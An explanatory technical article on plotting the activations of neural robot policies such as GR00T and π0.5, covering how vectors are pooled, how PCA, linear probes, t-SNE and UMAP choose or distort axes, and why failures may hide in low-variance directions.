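# Visualising the learned representations of neural policies: unsupervised projections and probe-defined axes

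## What a plot of a policy's activations shows

In robotics and reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that turns an observation into an action. In a neural policy, the rule is a trained network, which computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes an observation. The individual numbers have no predefined meaning. Researchers plot each list as a dot to learn what the policy distinguishes, such as whether dots from failed runs lie apart from dots from successful ones. A list can have thousands of entries but a dot has only two coordinates, so every such plot depends on how researchers choose to reduce the list to two numbers.

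### From camera images to vectors

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are networks pretrained on images and text and then trained further to output motor commands. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, a VLA with 3 billion parameters, has two parts. A vision-language backbone processes the camera images and a written instruction such as "put the mushroom on the plate". A second network, a 32-layer diffusion transformer, takes the backbone's output and the current state of the robot's body and produces the commands.

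GR00T outputs its commands in chunks. On LIBERO-X, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, each chunk contains eight actions, which the arm carries out in 400 milliseconds before the model runs again on new images. Each cycle is a policy step. A rollout is one run of the policy on a task, ending in success, failure or the time limit. At 400 milliseconds per step, a 60-second rollout has 150 policy steps. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. They recorded 3,180 simulated rollouts of GR00T N1.7 and of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, and used them to train VLA-TuG, a small network that predicts failures before they happen. They also plotted the recordings, and they describe how they made the plots in enough detail to trace a single dot back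 to the camera images.

The backbone is a stack of layers, each of which receives a vector z, computes a correction f(z) and passes on the sum, z + f(z). The vector a layer produces for a given input is its activation. A layer's activations lie in a latent space, a high-dimensional space with one dimension for each number in the vector. A transformer carries many vectors through the stack, one for each token, where a token is a patch of an image or a fragment of a word. A single policy step therefore produces many vectors at every layer, which have to be reduced to one to plot the step as a single point.

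### Making one dot

Plotting a policy's activations requires choosing a layer to read them from. Podolinsky and colleagues read GR00T at layer 16 and π0.5 at layer 18. Layer 16 is a natural choice for GR00T because it is the last layer of the backbone that GR00T keeps. According to Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, the backbone comes with 28 text layers, and GR00T discards the top 12 when it loads. Podolinsky and colleagues say they did not analyse the choice of layer systematically, and another layer might have given a different picture. The choice also limits what the plot can show. The state of the robot's body enters GR00T after the backbone, so a dot from layer 16 reflects the arm's posture only as far as the cameras show it.

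Podolinsky and colleagues then average the token vectors separately for the camera that views the scene, the camera on the robot's wrist, and the instruction. Each average has 2,048 numbers, and joining the three end to end gives a vector of 6,144 numbers that represents the whole policy step. *SAFE* (2025), an earlier study of failure detection in VLAs, compares four other methods: taking the first token's vector, taking the last token's vector, averaging all the vectors, and joining the first to the last.

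Averaging activations, also called pooling, can discard a great deal of information. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5, which carries 50 action tokens for each chunk of movement. These networks re-express an activation as a sum of a few learned features and then rebuild it. The researchers wrote the rebuilt activations back into the policy while the robot was running. When they used the average of the 50 tokens, task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the rebuilt vectors accounted for more than 95% of the variance in the averaged ones. The average no longer distinguished approaching an object from handling it or from finishing the task. A vector can therefore be a faithful summary by the usual statistical standard and still lack information the robot needs. SmolVLA, a smaller model in the same study, tolerated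 averaging. VLA-TuG averages image and instruction tokens rather than action tokens, so the π0.5 result doesn't show how much information VLA-TuG's 6,144 numbers have lost.

Readers most easily overlook the choice of time step. Each policy step usually gets one dot, coloured red if the whole rollout failed and blue if it succeeded. But a rollout that ends badly can begin well. Podolinsky and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to mark the earliest moment in the video when the decisive mistake becomes apparent. In LIBERO-X rollouts where the robot had the right object and target but put the object down wrongly, that moment came 21.9 seconds in on average. At 400 milliseconds a step, that is about 55 red dots from before anything had visibly gone wrong.

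The way rollouts end can also make a plot misleading. In LIBERO, an older benchmark of the same family, the simulator stops a rollout when the robot completes the task but lets a failing one run to the time limit. All the latest dots therefore come from failures, and, as *SAFE* points out, a failure detector that only counted elapsed steps would be perfect. *SAFE* therefore scores all the rollouts of a task at the length of the shortest one. Podolinsky and colleagues instead drop from their plots every step of a failed rollout after the marked mistake.

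### From 6,144 numbers to two

Call the vector for one policy step x, and centre it by subtracting the average vector of the whole data set. A linear projection needs two fixed vectors a and b, each with 6,144 entries, and places the dot at

y = (a·x, b·x).

The product a·x is a weighted sum, in which each number in x is multiplied by the matching number in a. The VLA-TuG vector is three averages joined end to end, one from each camera and one from the instruction, so its horizontal coordinate is the sum of three contributions. Anyone who knows a can work out which of them adds most to the spread of the dots.

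All linear plots share this formula, and all of them discard every direction but two. If a and b have length one and are perpendicular, the loss is easy to state exactly. Write r for the part of x that lies in the remaining 6,142 directions. For any two policy steps, with vectors x and x′,

|x − x′|² = |y − y′|² + |r − r′|².

The left side is the squared distance in latent space, and the first term on the right is the squared distance on the page. The plot doesn't show the second term, but that term can't be negative, so dots that are far apart on the page belong to vectors that are at least that far apart in latent space. Dots that overlap may belong to vectors that are close together or far apart, so overlap in a linear plot is much weaker evidence than a gap.

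Two popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are not linear and have no a or b. They move the dots until points that are near neighbours in latent space are mostly near neighbours on the page.

### Clusters, boundaries and use

When the red and blue dots lie apart, people conclude that the classes form clusters, that a flat boundary can divide them, or that the policy uses the difference between them. These are different conclusions, and people often don't notice which one they have drawn.

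A class forms a cluster when its members lie close together, with emptier space around them. A flat boundary is the set of points x where w·x + c = 0, for some weight vector w and some number c. It divides the classes well if nearly all failures lie on the side where w·x + c is positive and nearly all successes lie on the side where it is negative. The linear separability of the classes is how well a flat boundary can divide them in the full latent space.

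Visible clustering and linear separability do not imply each other. For example, successes and failures might both spread over 20 units in hundreds of directions but differ by one unit in a single direction, along which each group barely varies. They would look like one cloud, but a flat boundary could separate them without error. Alternatively, the activations might form three tight, distinct clusters in a row, with failures in the middle and successes at either end. No single flat boundary could then separate the failures from the successes.

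Researchers train a probe to find out whether a boundary exists. A probe is a small model that predicts a label from a policy's activations while the policy stays frozen. Alain and Bengio introduced linear classifier probes in 2016, according to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026). A linear probe computes the sum w·x + c. Probes can also predict labels other than success or failure. In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on successful runs of π0.5 to estimate how much of a task remained, and raised an alarm when the estimated progress lagged too far behind the elapsed time.

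The usual measure of such a score is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. If three failures score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two successes score 0.6 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues report 0.788 for their monitor on six simulated tasks. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold and works just as well on one coordinate of a plot as on the output of a probe.

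A grade means little unless it comes from held-out rollouts or tasks, which played no part in fitting the probe or the axes or in choosing among candidates. This matters especially when the activations have thousands of dimensions. The LIBERO-X part of the VLA-TuG data, for example, has 2,180 rollouts. Taking one vector from each gives fewer points than dimensions, so some flat boundary separates the points perfectly under any labelling, even a random one, barring coincidences such as duplicate points. Perfect separation of the training data would therefore not be evidence that the activations encode the label.

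Held-out tasks are a harder test than held-out rollouts of familiar tasks, because a boundary that holds for new rollouts may not hold for a new task. Podolinsky and colleagues split the rollouts of familiar tasks into 65% for training, 15% for picking the best version of the network, 10% for setting the alarm threshold and 10% held out for testing. They also held out some tasks entirely. In one arrangement these were 43 of the 218 LIBERO-X tasks, and in the hardest one they were all the tasks that required a particular skill, such as pushing a button.

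Even a boundary that does well on held-out data can't show whether the policy uses the difference, because that is a causal question. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, examined Octo-Small, a small robot policy that receives the previous camera frame along with the current one. A linear probe could partly recover the previous scene from the activations at every layer after the first, explaining at most about 40% of the variance. Liao and Cao then replaced the activations that carried the previous frame with those from another episode and measured how much the robot's action changed. The policy relied on the previous frame significantly more than usual only when they blacked out the current one completely. That effect disappeared by the middle of the network, although the probe still worked up to the final layer.

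Whether a policy uses information it encodes can also depend on the situation, so any claim that it does should specify when. Grant and colleagues found that all five VLAs they studied encode the instruction. Yet when they gave one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, an empty instruction, it still succeeded in 96% of rollouts on a set of tasks where the scene mostly reveals the goal, compared with 99.2% with the instruction. On another set, where the scene does not reveal the goal, success fell from 98.8% to 12%.

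### Axes with and without labels

There are two broad ways to choose a and b in the formula y = (a·x, b·x). The first is to compute them from the activations alone. Principal component analysis (PCA), the most common method, picks the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and the points are coloured by label afterwards. The second is to fit them to labels, by training a linear probe to tell failure from success and using its weight vector w as an axis of the plot, called a probe axis. The labels then affect the positions of the points as well as their colours. A plot with at least one probe axis is called a probe plane.

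Labels can also affect a plot by shaping the vectors before they are projected. Podolinsky and colleagues used PCA for all their plots, fitted the axes to training rollouts and drew the unseen tasks on the same axes. They plotted four kinds of vector, but only the one with 6,144 numbers comes straight from the policy. The other three come from inside VLA-TuG, which they had already trained to recognise failures, so labels had influenced those vectors before PCA was applied.

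## Plotting the directions of greatest variance with PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the axes of a plot without using labels, so it does not favour directions that separate success from failure. Whether the points coloured by success and failure separate in the plot depends on how much of the total variation comes from the difference between the two classes.

### Finding the axes

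Start with n activation vectors of d numbers each, and subtract their average, m, from all of them. Then compute the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ (x − m)(x − m)ᵀ,

summing over all n vectors. C is a table with d rows and d columns. The entry in row j and column k is the average product of the j-th and k-th centred numbers. The diagonal therefore holds the variance of each number, and the other entries record which numbers rise and fall together. For the 6,144-number vectors that Podolinsky and colleagues plotted, C has almost 38 million entries.

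If a is a direction of length one, the variance of the points along it is aᵀCa. PCA looks for the a that makes this as large as possible. At the maximum, Ca must point the same way as a, because otherwise tilting a slightly towards Ca would increase the variance. So

Ca = λa

for some number λ. A vector with this property is an eigenvector of C, and λ is its eigenvalue, which equals the variance along a. C always has d perpendicular eigenvectors. Ranked by eigenvalue, they are the principal components, and the usual plot takes the top two as its axes.

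The explained variance of the plot is

(λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d).

The denominator is the total variance, which equals the sum of the variances of the d original numbers. If a plot explains 55% of the variance, the other 45% of the average squared distance from the mean lies in directions the plot doesn't show.

In a simple example, each activation has two numbers, both with variance 5, and the average product of the centred numbers is 4. The variance is 5 + 4 = 9 along the diagonal where both numbers rise together, and 5 − 4 = 1 along the perpendicular diagonal, where one rises as the other falls. These variances are the two eigenvalues, so the first component explains 90% of the total variance.

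Some of a PCA plot's appearance is arbitrary. If a is an eigenvector, so is −a, so two programs can draw mirror images of the same plot. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a slightly different sample of rollouts can rotate the two axes within the plane they span. It is therefore risky to name a single axis "progress" or "grip" based on what seems to change along it.

### Scaling the numbers first

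The results of PCA depend on the units of the data. Multiplying the first number in the small example by ten makes the first component explain 99.6% of the variance and point within five degrees of that number's own axis. The two numbers are just as correlated as before, but the plot now shows little except the first number.

In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) avoided this by standardising, which means dividing each centred number by its standard deviation. Every number then has variance 1, and the example gives 90% again whichever units it started in. But a number that barely changes from one policy step to the next now counts as much as one that swings widely, and if its small changes are noise, standardising magnifies that noise.

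The choice matters especially for vectors joined from several parts, such as the two camera averages and the instruction average in VLA-TuG. If the numbers from the wrist camera vary three times as widely as those from the scene camera, they contribute nine times the variance, and the axes mostly describe the wrist camera's view. Rescaling each part so that all three have the same total variance prevents this without magnifying individual numbers. Each of these options affects the axes, so a plot is hard to interpret unless the researchers report which one they used.

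### When task or time dominates

Recordings of a policy usually cover many tasks, so their total variance is the sum of the variance within tasks and the variance between the tasks' averages. The variance between averages can be large because the cameras record different scenes in different tasks. When it is large, the top two components mostly separate one task from another.

A PCA plot can appear to separate failures from successes when it only separates tasks. Suppose a policy attempts task A and task B 100 times each and fails 90 times at A and 10 times at B. An axis that divides the tasks perfectly ranks failures above successes with a ROC-AUC of 0.90, even if it contains no information about which attempts at a given task will fail. If the points were coloured by outcome, each task's cloud would be mostly one colour. Subtracting each task's average representation before running PCA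 removes the difference between tasks and leaves only the variation within them. For a held-out task, computing this average requires some rollouts, which are available when plotting afterwards but not when monitoring a robot's first attempt.

Time can dominate in the same way. As the arm moves from its starting position to the goal, the images change and the activations drift. A steady drift over a distance L has variance L²/12, so a drift of about 35 units contributes a variance of 100. If that exceeds the variance in every other direction, the horizontal axis mostly shows elapsed time. In LIBERO, only failing rollouts run to the time limit, so the points at the late end are all failures, shown in red. Comparing all rollouts at the same step or subtracting the average activation for each step removes the problem.

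### Drawing new points on old axes

To place new rollouts on an existing plot, researchers reuse m, the scaling and the two axes from the original data. Harley and colleagues did this with their test images, and Podolinsky and colleagues did it with unseen tasks. Refitting PCA to the new rollouts would move the axes, so the same position would mean different things on the two plots.

Axes fitted to the training rollouts can also hide how new data differ. An unseen task might shift the activations in a direction along which the training rollouts hardly varied. The new points would then appear in the middle of the plot and look ordinary, even though they lie far from its plane in latent space. The explained variance of the original data doesn't reveal this, but a much lower value for the new points means that they vary mostly in directions the plot leaves out. A shift common to all the new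 points changes their average but not their variance, so it's also worth measuring how far that average lies from the plane.

### A class difference that PCA leaves out

In a hypothetical latent space with 100 dimensions, successes and failures form two equally large classes. Within each class the activations follow a normal distribution, with variance 100 along axis 1, 25 along axis 2 and 1 along each of the other 98 axes. The class averages differ only along axis 3, where they are 4 units apart.

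Axes 1 and 2 contribute 125 to the total variance. On axis 3, each class average lies 2 units from the overall average, so the variance is 2² = 4 between the classes plus 1 within them, or 5. The other 97 axes contribute 1 each, which brings the total to 227. PCA therefore picks axes 1 and 2, which explain 125/227, or about 55%, of the variance. The two classes have identical distributions on both axes, so the red and blue dots overlap completely. Someone who saw this mixed cloud and the 55% figure could easily conclude that the policy does not distinguish success from failure.

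Yet a boundary halfway between the class averages on axis 3 classifies 97.7% of the points correctly. A point falls on the wrong side only if it lies more than two standard deviations from its class average towards the other class. The ROC-AUC along axis 3 is 0.998, compared with 0.5 along either axis of the plot.

If the class averages differ by g along axis 3, the variance on that axis is 1 + g²/4. PCA shows the separation only when this exceeds the variance of 25 on axis 2, which requires g to be greater than √96, or about 9.8. At that distance, a classifier using axis 3 would make roughly one mistake in two million. When g is between 4 and 9.8 units, the classes are easy to tell apart along axis 3, but the plot shows them as one cloud.

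The gap must be even wider when the classes are unequal in size. If a fraction p of the points are failures, a gap of g units adds p(1 − p)g² to the variance. With 10% failures, the 4-unit gap adds 1.44 instead of 4, and the averages would have to be about 16.3 units apart before axis 3 entered the plot. PCA is therefore most likely to leave out failure when the recordings come from a good policy, which rarely fails.

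Standardising doesn't help here. It gives all 100 axes a variance of 1, and because they are uncorrelated, every direction then has the same variance. The top two components then explain about 2% of the variance, and sampling noise determines their directions. Plotting the third component of the original data does help, because axis 3 has the third-largest variance.

### Why useful information can have low variance

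The example matters mainly if a trained network can use features that have little variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this with networks whose task they controlled completely. They trained a small four-layer network to output two facts about lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two facts were statistically independent, and by the end of training the network output both perfectly on lists outside the training set.

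The researchers then examined the last layer before the output, where both facts have the same role because the network computes each one as a single weighted sum of the activations. To measure how strongly the layer represents a fact, they predicted the activations from that fact and recorded the share of total variance the prediction explained. In the 100-dimensional example, the corresponding share for success and failure is 4/227, or 1.8%.

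*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a network of this kind, the easy fact accounts for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. In a plot of the top two components, the activations form two clean clusters according to the easy fact, and the hard one has no clear influence on where the dots fall. A reader of that plot would think the network did something much simpler than it does. Looking at individual units gives the same impression, because most respond to the easy fact, and even those that carry the hard one tend to vary more with the easy one.

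The low-variance information affected the network's answers. In the 2024 experiments, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with and without each fact and added or subtracted multiples of it. Moving along the hard fact's direction reversed the network's answer about that fact, and changed the easy answer only when the shift was extremely large. Reversing the hard answer also took a much smaller shift than reversing the easy one, as one would expect when the activations with and without the hard fact lie closer together.

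Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy fact almost at once, and that fact's variance keeps growing long afterwards, especially while the network is learning the hard one. Training on the hard fact first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a complicated function in several ways, each with its own intermediate steps, which spread the relevant variance over more directions. The gap vanished when the researchers counted every pattern of the four relevant inputs and also trained the network on the hard fact first.

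Facts that were true of 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult facts that were true of half. Some of this difference may be arithmetic, since the variance of a binary feature, p(1 − p), is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%, but the researchers point out that networks also learn common features earlier.

The bias towards simple features has exceptions. In one experiment, ResNets, which are image networks with shortcut connections between layers, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, even though they learned colour faster. And when the researchers trained the small networks with Adam, a common optimiser, and randomly switched off a moderate share of units during training, the networks represented the hard fact slightly more strongly than the easy one. But in other networks too, variance is a poor guide to how much the network depends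 on a feature.

It is less certain how this carries over to robot policies. These experiments trained the network to output both facts, whereas a vision-language-action model outputs movements and is not trained to output whether it is about to fail. Failure might account for little variance for the reasons Lampinen and colleagues identify, or because the policy barely encodes it. The colours in a PCA plot would overlap in both cases, so the plot can't distinguish between them.

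Lampinen and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that trying to fix the problem by treating all directions alike, regardless of variance, would introduce another large bias, because many directions are noise. Their small network has two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last layer have no effect on its behaviour. They also doubt that interventions alone will solve the problem. Researchers usually intervene on directions that PCA or a similar method has already found, and a successful intervention on one of those doesn't show what the method missed.

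### Looking past the first two components

The easiest remedy is to plot more components. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, gives an example where the right answer is known. He trained a small transformer to predict sequences that combine five independent random processes. Each token encodes one output from every process, so the vocabulary has 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432 tokens. To predict well, the transformer has to track all five processes at once in activations of 128 numbers.

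Components 1 and 2 clearly separate the outputs of two processes. The other three processes each have three hidden states, so an estimate of how likely each state is can be drawn as a point in a triangle. These triangles show up best in components 5 to 7 for one process and among components 8 to 11 for the other two. The usual plot, which shows only components 1 and 2, would reveal two processes but not how many were missing.

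The components do not match the processes one-to-one either. Every view that Levinson selected for one process also clearly separates the outputs of at least one other process. PCA makes its axes perpendicular and the coordinates along them uncorrelated across the data, but an axis need not correspond to a single thing the network represents.

Looking at more components can also let the labels influence the choice of axes, which PCA was supposed to avoid. Levinson knew the true processes and could choose the components that displayed each one best. Eleven components make 55 pairs, and a researcher who colours every pair by success and failure and publishes the one that separates them best has used the labels to choose the axes. The researcher then needs to confirm the separation on held-out rollouts, as with a probe.

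### How much a low explained variance matters

A PCA plot can show real structure even when its components explain little of the variance. The policy in *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) controls eight kinds of four-legged robot. It relies on a world model, a network that learns to predict how a robot's body will move, and chooses actions from the model's latent state, a vector of 3,072 numbers. The researchers ran the policy for 128 stretches of 32 steps on each robot, collected 32,768 latent vectors and plotted them along their top two principal components.

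The plot's two directions explain only 7.9% of the variance, but that is more than a hundred times the roughly 0.07% that two directions would explain if all 3,072 had the same variance. The plot groups the robots by body type. Three versions of the ANYmal robot overlap in one large cluster. Unitree's A1, Go1 and Go2 form a continuous band with Boston Dynamics' Spot, and Unitree's much heavier B2 lies on its own. Within each group, the dots change gradually from slow walking to fast.

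The gaps in the plot are real, since PCA's projection cannot exaggerate distances, but they are not necessarily evidence of learning. The researchers treat the groups as strong evidence that the world model has internalised families of bodies, and stress that nobody gave it the robots' identities as labels to predict. But at every step the world model receives a description of the robot's limbs, mass and motors as an input. This description is different for each robot and stays the same while it walks. Similar bodies have similar descriptions, so some grouping by body type would appear even if the network did little more than pass its input along. This objection applies less to the shading by speed, although the network also receives the robot's speed as an input.

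The same work shows how easily people read too much into overlap. The latent state has two parts, one that carries memory from step to step and one that summarises the current moment. Plotted separately, the memory part forms clusters by robot, and the other forms a single mixed cloud. The researchers conclude that the second part does not encode the robot's identity again. As evidence, they report that differences between robots account for only 9.8% of its variance, and that its silhouette score, which is 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, is 0.033.

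Neither number measures linear separability. In the 100-dimensional example, the difference between the classes accounts for 1.8% of the variance and the silhouette score would be about 0.02, yet a single weighted sum classifies 97.7% of the points correctly. The second part of the latent state may well contain little about the robot's body, but with these figures a classifier could still identify the robot from it almost every time. Training a classifier and testing it on held-out walks would show whether it can.

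### When PCA is the right tool

PCA's main strength is that it chooses its axes without using the class labels, so it is unlikely to create a false separation between the classes. Suppose 100 failures and 100 successes are plotted as one dot each, and their labels are shuffled at random. On any given PCA axis, the averages of the two groups will typically differ by about 0.14 standard deviations, which is too little to see. A linear probe trained on the same 200 points, each a vector of 6,144 numbers, could separate the shuffled groups perfectly. A clear gap in a PCA plot therefore needs an explanation other than overfitting, but that explanation may be a difference between tasks, or something in the images that even an untrained network would pass on.

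The sample size for this reasoning is the number of rollouts, not the number of dots, because consecutive policy steps resemble each other. Ten one-minute rollouts of GR00T can produce 1,500 dots but only ten independent examples of success or failure. With so few examples, most of the red dots can fall on one side by chance.

PCA also works well when differences between classes are a main source of variation. Harley and colleagues applied it to a ResNet that sorts small photographs into ten categories with 92.5% accuracy. They projected the activations of each of its eight blocks onto the leading components and trained three simple classifiers on the projections. In the last three blocks, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of the network's accuracy. In the later half of the network, the components needed to reach that accuracy explained only 20% to 40% of the variance. Late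 in such a network, the activations for each category move towards their average (neural collapse), so the distances between categories become large relative to the distances within them.

Earlier in the network, by contrast, one of the three classifiers, which draws flat boundaries, kept improving as Harley and colleagues gave it more components, up to the full set. The low-variance components contained information about the categories and not only noise, which agrees with what Lampinen and colleagues found in their much smaller networks.

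Success and failure are probably poorly separated in a robot policy's activations, like the categories in the ResNet's early blocks. Training the ResNet to classify the ten categories pushed them apart, but a policy that learns to imitate movements isn't trained to distinguish success from failure. VLA-TuG is, because it learns from failure labels, so PCA should separate the two more easily in VLA-TuG's own layers than in the activations it receives from the policy.

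### Other ways to rank directions without labels

Variance is only one way to rank directions, and some training methods make it useless. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (Jang and Ryoo, 2026) studies a world model that compresses each camera image to 192 numbers. A planner searches for actions whose predicted result lies close to the goal in this latent space. To stop the model from mapping every image to the same point, its training includes a penalty that pushes the latent vectors towards a normal distribution with equal variance in all directions. If the penalty worked perfectly, the covariance matrix would be the identity, and choosing the top components would be no better than choosing directions at random. The standardised version of the 100-dimensional example has the same problem.

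Like PCA, Jang and Ryoo's method uses no labels, but it ranks directions by predictability rather than variance. They fitted a matrix A that predicts the next latent vector from the current one, so that z′ ≈ Az. Every direction has variance 1 both before and after the step, so the noise left over from the prediction has covariance I − AAᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. They kept the eigenvectors of this covariance matrix with the smallest eigenvalues, which are the directions the model can predict with the least uncertainty.

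They tested what the selected directions contain by training linear probes to recover the true positions of objects. In a maze task, eight selected directions accounted for 90% of the variance in position on held-out episodes, compared with 14% for eight random ones. In a task where an agent moves between two rooms, the figures were 83% and 7%. Measuring the distance to the goal along selected directions also produced better plans than measuring it along the top principal components. On average, the success rate was 3.2 percentage points higher in the standard setting and 13.1 points higher when the planner had to plan further ahead.

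Ranking directions by predictability instead can cause the same kind of omission as in the 100-dimensional example. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the 32 most predictable directions recovered the cube's horizontal position almost perfectly but did not recover its height at all, whereas 32 random directions accounted for 24% of the variance in height. A plot on the two most predictable directions would therefore not have shown whether the arm had lifted the cube.

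### When two fixed axes do not fit everywhere

Even where variance is a sensible criterion, the directions of greatest variance may differ between regions of latent space. In *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering*, Lee (2026) replayed demonstrations of a simulated manipulation task through a transformer policy trained to imitate them, and collected about 27,000 activations of 512 numbers each. The top 29 components explain 90% of the variance, so the activations occupy a small part of the 512-dimensional space.

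Lee then divided the activations into eight clusters and ran PCA separately in each, keeping 29 components. He compared each pair of the resulting subspaces by measuring 29 angles between them, which would all be zero if the subspaces were identical. The average over all pairs was 44.7 degrees. Two unrelated 29-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space would have angles mostly above 60 degrees, so the clusters share much of their variation, but far from all of it. Some of the 44.7 degrees may be sampling noise, because the weaker components in each cluster have similar eigenvalues, which makes their directions hard to estimate. Comparing random halves of a single cluster would show how much of the angle is due to noise.

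Lee interprets the result as a sign that the activations lie near a curved surface. If they do, a single pair of axes can display the variation in one phase of a task and flatten it in another, as a photograph of a globe shows the centre clearly but compresses the edges. Meeting the 90% threshold doesn't prevent this. Harley and colleagues question the threshold on other grounds, having found that most of the variance in their ResNet was unnecessary for telling the categories apart.

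The data used to fit the axes also limit what they can show. Lee used only the expert demonstrations that the policy was trained on, and axes fitted to those describe how good runs differ from one another. If failing runs differ from good ones along a direction that varies little among the demonstrations, PCA will rank that direction near the bottom. A plot meant to compare success with failure should use axes fitted to both successful and failed rollouts.

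Lee himself wanted to make the policy more robust. While the robot was running, he shrank the components of each activation that vary little in the demonstrations, assuming that unusual values there are mostly errors. He did this in curved coordinates that a second network had learned from the demonstrations. On four tasks with noise added to the policy's observations, this raised the success rate by 3.7 to 12.0 percentage points. On the task where he compared the two kinds of coordinates, the curved ones gave a higher average success rate than the straight axes of PCA, whether he discarded the low-variance components or only shrank them.

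## Plotting neighbourhoods with t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep neighbouring activations together instead of projecting them onto fixed directions, often show crisp islands where PCA shows a single cloud. Which dots share an island is usually informative, but the size of the islands and the gaps between them depend heavily on the method.

### How t-SNE places the dots

In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, a variant of an earlier method that crowded dots together in the centre of the map. It begins with a probability for every pair of activations:

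p(j|i) = exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|xᵢ − xₖ|² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all activations except xᵢ. Imagine drawing a neighbour for xᵢ in a lottery that favours nearby activations. The chance of drawing xⱼ is p(j|i), and σᵢ sets how quickly the chances fall with distance.

Researchers choose one perplexity for the whole data set, and the program searches for the σᵢ that gives each activation that perplexity. Perplexity works as an effective number of neighbours. It is defined as 2ᴴ, where H = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy of the probabilities, so probabilities spread evenly over 30 activations have a perplexity of 30. If an activation has only three others around it, at distances 1, 2 and 3, then σᵢ = 1 gives them probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the perplexity is 1.7. With σᵢ = 2 the probabilities are 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, and the perplexity is 2.8. Because a larger σᵢ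 raises the perplexity, activations in sparse regions of latent space need a larger σᵢ than those in crowded ones to reach the chosen value.

The program averages the probabilities in both directions, so that pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n for n activations. It then gives every activation a dot yᵢ on the page and computes a matching value for each pair of dots:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + |yₖ − yₗ|²)⁻¹,

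with the sum running over all pairs of different dots. The function 1/(1 + d²) replaces the bell curve because a page has so little room. In hundreds of dimensions, hundreds of activations can all be equally far from one another, but on a page only three dots can. Because 1/(1 + d²) has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls slowly, dissimilar pairs can spread out. To reach one hundredth of the maximum similarity, two dots must be 2.1 units apart under the bell curve exp(−d²) but almost 10 units apart under 1/(1 + d²). This relieves the crowding, but it also opens wide gaps between groups that differ only moderately.

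Finally, the program moves the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ),

which is zero when every qᵢⱼ equals pᵢⱼ. Each term carries the weight pᵢⱼ, so tearing two close neighbours apart costs more than placing two unrelated activations side by side. In effect, all dots repel one another and neighbours also attract. Programs usually strengthen the attraction at the start, in a phase called early exaggeration, so that neighbours gather before the map spreads out.

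### How UMAP differs

*UMAP* (2018) introduced Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection, which starts from a graph joining each activation to its k nearest neighbours. The link from xᵢ to xⱼ has the weight

v(j|i) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, ρᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to its nearest neighbour, and σᵢ again adapts to local crowding. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, and activations outside the nearest k get 0. If a link has weight 0.6 in one direction and 0.5 in the other, UMAP combines them into 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8.

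In the plot, UMAP measures the similarity of two dots a distance d apart as 1/(1 + a·d²ᵇ), which is the t-SNE function when a and b are both 1. It minimises a cross-entropy that penalises both separating linked activations and putting unlinked ones together. Checking every unlinked pair would take too long, so at each step the program pushes dots away from a few others picked at random. Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray (2021) explain this shortcut, called negative sampling, in *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants*.

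UMAP is usually faster than t-SNE, but its neighbour graph gives little reason to rely on the common view, repeated in *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025), that it also preserves global structure better. If no links connect two groups of activations, the graph doesn't record how far apart they are, and their positions in the plot depend on the starting layout and the random pushes between points.

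### What a map can show

Both maps show which activations are neighbours more reliably than they show anything else, though even this is approximate. In latent space, one activation can be the nearest neighbour of thousands of others, but a dot on a page can be the nearest neighbour of at most six. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) cite their own related proof that any method that draws data in a fixed number of dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods in almost all data sets.

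An island's size is almost no guide to how widely its activations vary. If two groups of activations are far apart and identical except that all distances in one are ten times larger, that group's σᵢ values will also be ten times larger. Every p(j|i) is then unchanged, so nothing in t-SNE's objective makes it draw that group larger. Differences in density are lost for the same reason. UMAP also rescales distances locally, and Ghojogh and colleagues describe a variant, DensMAP, that is meant to preserve density.

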